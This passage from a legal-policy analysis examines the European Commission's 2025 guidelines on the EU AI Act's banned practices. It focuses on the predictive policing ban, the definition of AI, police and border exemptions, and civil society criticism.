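- **Places.** Police may use a map of where burglaries are likely (paragraph 212). But if a system feeds an area's score into the profile of a person, for example because they live there, it counts as predicting individual crime (paragraph 213).
- **Legal entities.** A customs authority may predict which companies will commit fraud (paragraph 215), though a sole trader still counts as a person (paragraph 216).
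- **Administrative offences.** Predicting petty traffic offences or tax irregularities is allowed (paragraph 217).
- **Ordinary business.** A company may generally assess its customers to protect its own interests, unless it is acting for the police or has a legal duty to predict crime (paragraphs 208 to 211).

The joint statement acknowledged that the Act's ban does not cover predictions about places, but asked for it to cover predictions with "criminal law and administrative consequences". The Commission refused, and the Act's words "criminal offence" support that decision. Still, the Commission's own examples, which could involve the same software, show how easily an authority could avoid the ban. A tax authority that profiles all taxpayers to predict *criminal* tax offences normally breaches ban (d) (paragraph 202). An authority looking for tax *irregularities* in an administrative investigation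 does not, even if it also gathers information about possible crimes (paragraph 217).

One safeguard is that an offence can still count as criminal if a member state calls it administrative, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law (paragraph 218). Another is that the social scoring ban may apply, as the Commission says it does to the first tax authority.

### "Solely", "support" and "objective and verifiable facts"

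Access Now, ECNL and Liberties all asked whether "solely" applies to personality traits as well as to profiling. If it applied only to profiling, the ban would cover every system that predicts crime from personality traits, whatever else the system used. The Commission chose the narrower ban, applying "solely" to both, based on recital 42 (paragraph 199). But it added that any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" (paragraph 202), so police can't avoid the ban by adding an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, to a list of nationalities.

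According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission suggests that there may be further exceptions to the ban but doesn't explain what they are. The criticism is fair, because the only exception police forces will find in paragraph 202 is for the use of objective facts.

The groups worried that police would pass off suspicion as fact. Access Now and ECNL cited Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* on several police lists and systems, including Amsterdam's Top400. They said the Top400's indicators of criminality included mere suspicion of involvement in crime and having changed primary school at least three times. Liberties wanted a judge or another independent authority to verify the facts. Access Now and ECNL also asked for a supervisory authority to approve each use.

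The Commission requires neither, and it doesn't define "objective and verifiable facts". It mainly has in mind cases where police already have a reasonable suspicion, because someone will then "normally" have assessed the facts (paragraph 201). In one example, two people suspected of planning an armed robbery have verifiably joined dark web chats about buying weapons (paragraph 214). By that standard, neither a change of school nor a rumour is enough. But the police largely decide for themselves whether their suspicion is reasonable. The Commission could hardly have demanded a judge's approval, which the Act requires for live facial recognition but not for crime prediction.

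ECNL is less convincing when it claims that Amsterdam's Top600, a list of people over 16, meets every condition of the ban. The criteria ECNL describes include an arrest for a serious crime, which is a fact linked to criminal activity even if it doesn't prove guilt. Another criterion is an appearance before a "bankruptcy judge", probably a mistranslation of the Dutch term for an examining magistrate.

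Access Now and ECNL wanted the ban to cover any system whose output plays a "determining role", rather than excluding it as "support" for a human assessment. They pointed to Sweden, where fraud controllers automatically investigated everyone whom the welfare algorithm had flagged as high risk. The Commission did not adopt their phrase, but it requires the human assessment to already be based on facts when the system is used (paragraph 206). In Sweden the score came before the investigation, so the system could not rely on the exclusion if it was predicting criminal fraud.

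One weakness of the exclusion, which the groups did not identify, is that the human assessment must rest on facts about a crime but the AI system can use almost any data. The Commission allows a judge deciding on pre-trial detention to use a tool trained on similar defendants' criminal histories and on factors such as age group, social behaviour, income and employment status (paragraph 214). The tool uses a profile to predict whether the accused will commit another offence, while the evidence concerns the offence they are already accused of.

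The same reasoning applies to tools for deciding on early release. ECNL argued that the ban covers RisCanvi, which Catalonia's justice system has used since 2009 to predict reoffending. Under the guidelines, the ban probably doesn't cover it unless officials simply follow the score.

The Commission relies on trained staff to notice bad predictions (paragraph 204), but one of its own examples shows how hard that is. It cites OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses to predict reoffending, in a footnote on the opportunities that predictive systems offer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation later found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The probation service had been using the tool about 44,000 times a year, and the Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it.

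### ProKid and ETIAS

Dutch police introduced ProKid in 2011. According to Access Now, the system predicted how likely a child was to be registered in a police database in relation to a crime. Police monitored the children and their families and referred them to youth care services. The joint statement asked the Commission to confirm that the ban covers such predictions, because police could claim that ProKid predicted an entry in a database, not an offence.

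That defence is poor. Nobody has a complete record of the crimes people commit, so crime prediction systems learn largely from police and court records. If predicting an entry in those records didn't count as predicting crime, hardly any system would fall under the ban. The Act also covers risk assessments made "in order to" predict offending, which was ProKid's purpose. Police can register a child who has done nothing wrong, but this only makes the prediction less reliable.

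The Commission comes close to agreeing, saying the ban is likely to cover a tool that rates children's risk of "future violent and property offending" from their links to siblings, friends and parents (paragraph 202). But police register the children because of the score, so the example doesn't settle whether predicting a registration is enough to trigger the ban. Police could also argue that a system using a child's own past offences does not rely solely on profiling.

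The claim about ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, is weaker. Access Now says ETIAS sorts travellers into migration, security and health risk profiles, using factors such as nationality, education and past rates of overstaying. The signatories called this criminal risk assessment where the law treats irregular stay or posing a risk to public security as a crime.

A health risk is not a crime. Overstaying may be a crime in one country and an administrative matter in another, and the ban can cover it only where it is a crime. The argument is strongest for security risks. If ETIAS predicted that a traveller would commit a terrorist offence because they matched a group profile, the Commission would regard this as profiling an individual (paragraph 196). A later human check would not bring the system within the exclusion, because the assessment would not have started from facts. But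 a "security risk" need not involve any particular crime, so ETIAS as a whole is not a criminal risk assessment.

The Commission does not use ETIAS as an example. It cites a Court of Justice ruling on the screening of air passengers' data, which requires human reviewers to apply objective criteria to every match (paragraph 205). It does not say whether the predictive policing ban covers such screening. The social scoring ban might suit the groups' case better, since it does not require a prediction of crime, but they would still have to show that the data came from an unrelated context or that the treatment was unjustified.

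### Statewatch's study of June 2025

On 30 June 2025, nearly five months after the guidelines, Statewatch published *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), a study of crime prediction in European policing. It combines research that partner organisations carried out in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain during 2023 and 2024. The researchers interviewed police, developers and people affected by the systems, filed freedom of information requests, and searched contracts and evaluations. Authorities rejected or ignored many of the requests, so the study is better evidence of which systems exist than of how often they lead to a search or an arrest.

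It covers systems that predict places, systems that assess people, AI video surveillance and police databases. Ferris and Lyall call the ban "vague and unclear" and think it possible that "many if not all" of the systems will remain legal. The Commission's reading mostly bears them out:

| System | What it predicts or detects | Probable position under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS, Bavaria | Where burglaries and vehicle thefts will happen | Outside the ban (212) |
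| VeriPol, Spain (discontinued) | Whether a crime report is false | Outside, because it concerns a past act (191) |
| VioGén, Spain | Risk of violence to someone who has reported an incident | Outside if police assess the reported facts (214) |
| RisCanvi, Spain | Whether a prisoner will reoffend | Outside if it only supports a human assessment (214) |
| RADAR-iTE, Germany | Risk posed by people whom police class as Islamist threats | Unclear; depends on the facts behind that classification (201 and 202) |

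Some of these tools may also fall outside the Act altogether. Ferris and Lyall found that most of the systems use classic statistics, not AI.

Ferris and Lyall's main criticism is that the exclusion for AI that supports human assessment "effectively renders the ban meaningless", because police can simply say they use AI this way. This goes too far as a reading of the guidelines. The Commission also requires prior facts about a crime, and their discussion of the ban cites the guidelines only on place-based systems. Their prediction about police behaviour is more plausible. Access Now had asked for authorities to bear the burden of proof for crime prediction too, but the Commission set out no such rule.

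The study is most persuasive on place-based systems, which the Commission leaves out because they do not, in principle, assess a specific individual. But police then deal with the individuals they find in the places these systems identify. In Berlin, police can search people in designated high-crime areas without concrete suspicion. In France, a source said that police had used hotspots from the now-discontinued PAVED system to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity checks. PAVED's variables included nationality, immigration and household income. Spain's national police used a patrol system that set a "police contact goal" for each nationality group in Madrid.

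None of these systems needs a profile of a named person, so the condition in paragraph 213 would not bring them under the ban. The Commission could not have changed this, because Article 5(1)(d) covers only risk assessments of natural persons. *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe* (2025), Statewatch's press release for the study, called on national and local legislatures to prohibit crime prediction systems.

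## Whether the guidelines or the law narrowed the bans

Critics often argue that exceptions have left the bans with little effect. Most of the groups' larger objections concern gaps in the Act itself, and the European Commission's guidelines can interpret Article 5 but not rewrite it. However, the Commission affected every ban by saying that the bans should be interpreted narrowly and by choosing how to distinguish AI from simpler software.

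### The Commission's case

According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, a Commission official told reporters that the aim was "to provide legal certainty" for companies and for the authorities that supervise them. That aim explains much of the guidelines' structure. The Commission breaks each ban into conditions that must all be met, so a company can stop checking its product at the first condition that doesn't apply.

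The Commission also argues that systems outside Article 5 still have to follow other rules. It says risk management and human oversight should help keep high-risk systems from becoming banned practices (paragraph 37). Providers can sometimes declare that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, but this doesn't exempt it from the bans (paragraph 38). Data protection, discrimination and employment law also continue to apply.

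The Commission's examples mostly point to a narrow reading of the Act's general exclusions. The national security exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells facial recognition for both national security and policing must comply with the Act (paragraph 25). The EU's police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex, must comply too (paragraph 28).

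### A narrow reading of the bans

The Commission took the same approach to the bans themselves. In the February 2025 guidelines, it argues that because violations of the bans interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines, the bans' "scope should be interpreted narrowly" (paragraph 57). The joint statement had asked for a broad interpretation.

The heavy fines are a sound reason to interpret the bans narrowly, because courts often interpret penalties strictly so that nobody faces a heavy fine for something the law didn't clearly forbid. But harm to other people's freedoms is a reason to interpret a ban broadly. Even the argument from fines is weak for public authorities, because each member state decides whether and how far to fine them (paragraph 55). A police force in a country without such fines would benefit from the narrow reading without facing the penalty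 that is supposed to justify it.

The Commission doesn't consistently follow its own rule in paragraph 57. It also says the Act must be interpreted in the light of fundamental rights (paragraph 51), and it defines terms such as "social behaviour" broadly. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the Commission as generally interpreting the bans broadly, and cites its warning against mixing targeted and untargeted scraping. The description is right about many individual terms, but paragraph 57 matters more in cases the Commission left open, such as aggression detection in schools, where a company or authority can now quote it in its defence.

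The main objections that apply to several or all of the bans have different origins:

| Objection | Origin of the problem |
|---|---|
| National security uses escape the Act | The Act |
| Police and migration authorities keep wide exceptions | The Act |
| European companies can export banned systems | The Act |
| Simple systems may not count as AI | Both |
| The bans should have a broad interpretation | The Commission's choice |
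| Authorities should have to prove that their systems are legal | The Commission's choice, which it made only for social scoring |
| The consultation was short and came without a draft | The Commission's choice |

### Simple systems and SyRI

The bans apply only to AI systems, so the definition of AI limits all of them. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". In the joint statement, the groups warned that developers could exploit this exclusion by replacing an AI system with a rule-based one that does the same thing.

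Suppose a welfare agency trains a model on past fraud investigations, and the model learns to flag everyone who rents, has moved twice in a year and uses little water. A programmer can write this as a single if-then rule that flags the same people, but the software that applies the rule doesn't learn. If the definition depended only on the software in use, the agency could escape the bans without treating anyone differently.

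The groups cited SyRI to show that a seemingly simple system can do serious harm. Dutch authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods to combine records from several public bodies and identify people at higher risk of committing fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law authorising it violated the right to private life.

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which the European Commission released in February 2025 and adopted on 29 July, do not mention SyRI. Whether a similar system counts as AI depends on how its developers built it.

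A system is probably AI if a machine-learning model produced its rules. The Commission counts the "building phase" as part of a system's life, and inference in that phase can be enough to make the system AI even if the finished software only applies fixed rules (paragraphs 10 and 28 to 31). Software counts as "basic data processing", which is outside the definition, only if it involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage (paragraph 46). This answers the objection about converted models in principle, but an inspector would have to find out where a rule came from, and an agency could claim its own staff had thought of it.

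It is less clear whether a system counts as AI if officials wrote its rules themselves. The Commission excludes systems that follow fixed rules written by humans but includes expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis software, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded (paragraph 39). A system that uses fraud indicators from experienced investigators could fit either description.

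The groups have most reason to worry about regression, a standard statistical method that can estimate a probability from several factors. The European Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods" (paragraph 42). It is unclear whether this also excludes ordinary regression models. The Commission adds that many years of use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing, yet it also lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI (paragraph 34). A logistic regression fraud score trained on labelled past cases fits both passages.

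This objection is properly aimed at the Commission. The recital excludes "simpler traditional software" and human-made rules, but a regression model derives its weights from data, and a method's age doesn't affect the harm it can do. The exclusion could matter greatly in policing, since Ferris and Lyall found that most of the crime prediction systems they studied use classic statistics. The Commission's other exclusions are less troubling. Its examples of "simple prediction" include forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average (paragraph 50).

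The Commission did not accept ECNL's proposal to presume that all predictive systems are AI, because it rules out any automatic determination (paragraph 62). The uncertainty is also a problem for industry. Citeline's *EU Clarifies AI System Definition, Including Specific Medical Technologies* called the definition helpful for makers of medical technology but said that grey areas remain.

### The exemptions that Statewatch described

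Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, published in April 2025, details the Act's exemptions for police and border authorities. Statewatch finished the manuscript in February and described the guidelines as forthcoming, so the report criticises the Act rather than the guidelines.

Statewatch points out that the AI Act's national security exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who uses it, so police could escape the Act by acting for national security. The European Commission agrees about purpose, but treats protecting *public* security as police work that the Act covers (paragraph 27). Following the Court of Justice, it reserves "national security" for threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. An ordinary climate protest would not qualify. But terrorism is also a crime, and the Commission doesn't explain how to tell whether a police unit fighting it is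 acting for national security or law enforcement. An intelligence agency may also hire a private company to run live facial recognition outside the Act (paragraph 26).

The Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. Statewatch feared that authorities would describe real deployments as research, and mentioned EU-funded border surveillance trials in Greece, including drone flights and sensors designed to see through foliage. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a town that wants to try out facial recognition on volunteers during carnival must comply with the Act or use one of its special testing regimes (paragraph 32). Under these regimes, Statewatch notes, police may test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would prevent the test.

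A visa applicant abroad has no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision that AI influenced, though data protection law may provide one. This gap matters less for the bans, which bind providers and deployers, so an EU authority that used a banned system to assess applicants abroad would probably still breach Article 5.

The bans in Article 5 apply to the EU's large migration and police databases, including the Visa Information System and the travel authorisation system ETIAS. The European Commission notes that the Act's transition periods do not affect Article 5, which covers old and new systems alike (paragraph 430). Statewatch's description of "a total exemption from the law until 2030" for these databases is therefore wrong about the bans. Databases in use before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to meet the high-risk requirements, but if profiling in ETIAS amounted to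 a banned practice, it would already be illegal.

Statewatch reports that Ireland opted out of the rules on crime prediction, live identification and biometric categorisation in policing. The EU treaties allow Ireland to stay out of some police cooperation measures, so the Commission could not have closed this gap. Denmark has a similar option, according to a footnote in the guidelines. EU data protection law and the Charter still apply in Ireland.

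The Commission does answer one of Statewatch's questions in the guidelines. EU police could send data to Interpol or a foreign government and use the results, even if the partner processed the data with an AI system that the Act would not permit. The Act exempts such cooperation if the partner provides "adequate safeguards", and Statewatch objected that nobody had explained who would judge them. The Commission assigns this task to the national market surveillance authorities responsible for policing, and says that European bodies remain accountable for how they use the results (paragraph 29).

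Secrecy may be a bigger problem for the bans than most of these exemptions. The Act puts high-risk systems for policing and migration in a non-public part of an EU register, and even there providers do not have to describe the data or operating logic. The legality of a crime prediction system can depend on whether it relies "solely" on profiling, and outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what data it uses.

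### How governments obtained the exemptions

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The investigation, for the journalism group Investigate Europe, appeared on 22 January 2025, before the guidelines.

In November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other countries, including Italy, Hungary and Sweden, later supported the French position. A year later, France and six others pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Greece wanted an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, and Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing as "an important tool". An official who was at the final negotiations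 said that the negotiators only began to discuss the bans at 6 a.m., after a night of talks.

Police forces lobbied too. Statewatch obtained a document crediting the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, with "important changes" to the governments' position, including on the definition of AI and on remote biometrics. The Board may have exaggerated its influence, and the governments' requests may not have caused the final wording. Still, the two investigations support the Commission's defence, because they show that governments pushed for these exemptions. A court would probably have rejected guidelines that interpreted them so narrowly that they had no effect.

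Maggiore and colleagues overstate the concessions that governments won. They write that police will be free to use biometric systems that determine race, religion or political opinions, but the Commission interprets the law enforcement exception more narrowly. They also say the Act allows predictive policing as long as humans oversee it, but the Act also requires prior facts about a crime.

The lawyers and academics interviewed disagreed about the practical effect. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected little effect because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight usually begins after a violation and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Ekker is right about the law, but the case of SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system, supports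 van Brakel's point, since the court ruled only after the authorities had used the system.

### Companies and lawyers

Lawyers who advise companies gave the guidelines a mixed reception. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) welcomed "much-needed legal certainty". *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* (2025), by Marcus Evans and Rosie Nance of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, was more reserved and divided the issues into answered and unanswered questions. The Act itself causes part of the difficulty because, as Kiefer observed in *AI Act in practice*, it contains many undefined legal terms.

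Companies have reason to find parts of the guidelines broad and unclear. The European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable manipulation, as far as feasible and proportionate (paragraph 40). A provider whose software can recognise emotions should act if it learns that a customer is using it on employees, but should not monitor its customers generally (paragraph 41). Neither the Act nor these paragraphs specify how much a provider must do, and misjudging this could lead to a heavy fine.

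Press coverage was closer to the groups' concerns. On 6 February 2025, two days after the guidelines appeared, Politico reported on loopholes for police. Biometric Update's *EU ban on unacceptable AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* also highlighted the exceptions the Act itself makes for police and border authorities.

### Enforcement and amendments since February 2025

About six months after the bans became enforceable in August 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and that enforcement was split among many bodies, sometimes several in one country. It is unclear whether any authority or court has applied Article 5 since.

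The European Commission says affected people can enforce the bans in national courts without waiting for a regulator, and can ask for an interim injunction (paragraph 432). Anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to a market surveillance authority (paragraph 53). A court case could test the narrow reading in paragraph 57, since judges don't have to follow the guidelines.

The Commission promised to review the guidelines in light of experience, and said it might amend or withdraw them (paragraph 434). It does not seem to have revised them. In October 2026, the *AI Act* overview on its website still referred readers to the February 2025 guidelines.

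When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it could say that the high-risk rules would soon cover most of what Article 5 left out. The amending law of 2026 weakened this general defence by postponing those rules for many systems. Emotion recognition at borders, for example, is not banned and will probably not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. The delay makes the groups' complaint that such uses remain legal more serious, though the Commission's reading of Article 5 did not cause the delay.

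Since 2 December 2026, the same law has banned AI-generated non-consensual intimate images. The joint statement had not asked for this ban, and the ban doesn't resolve any of the objections about policing, migration, national security or exports. But it shows that legislators can add to Article 5 when they want to.
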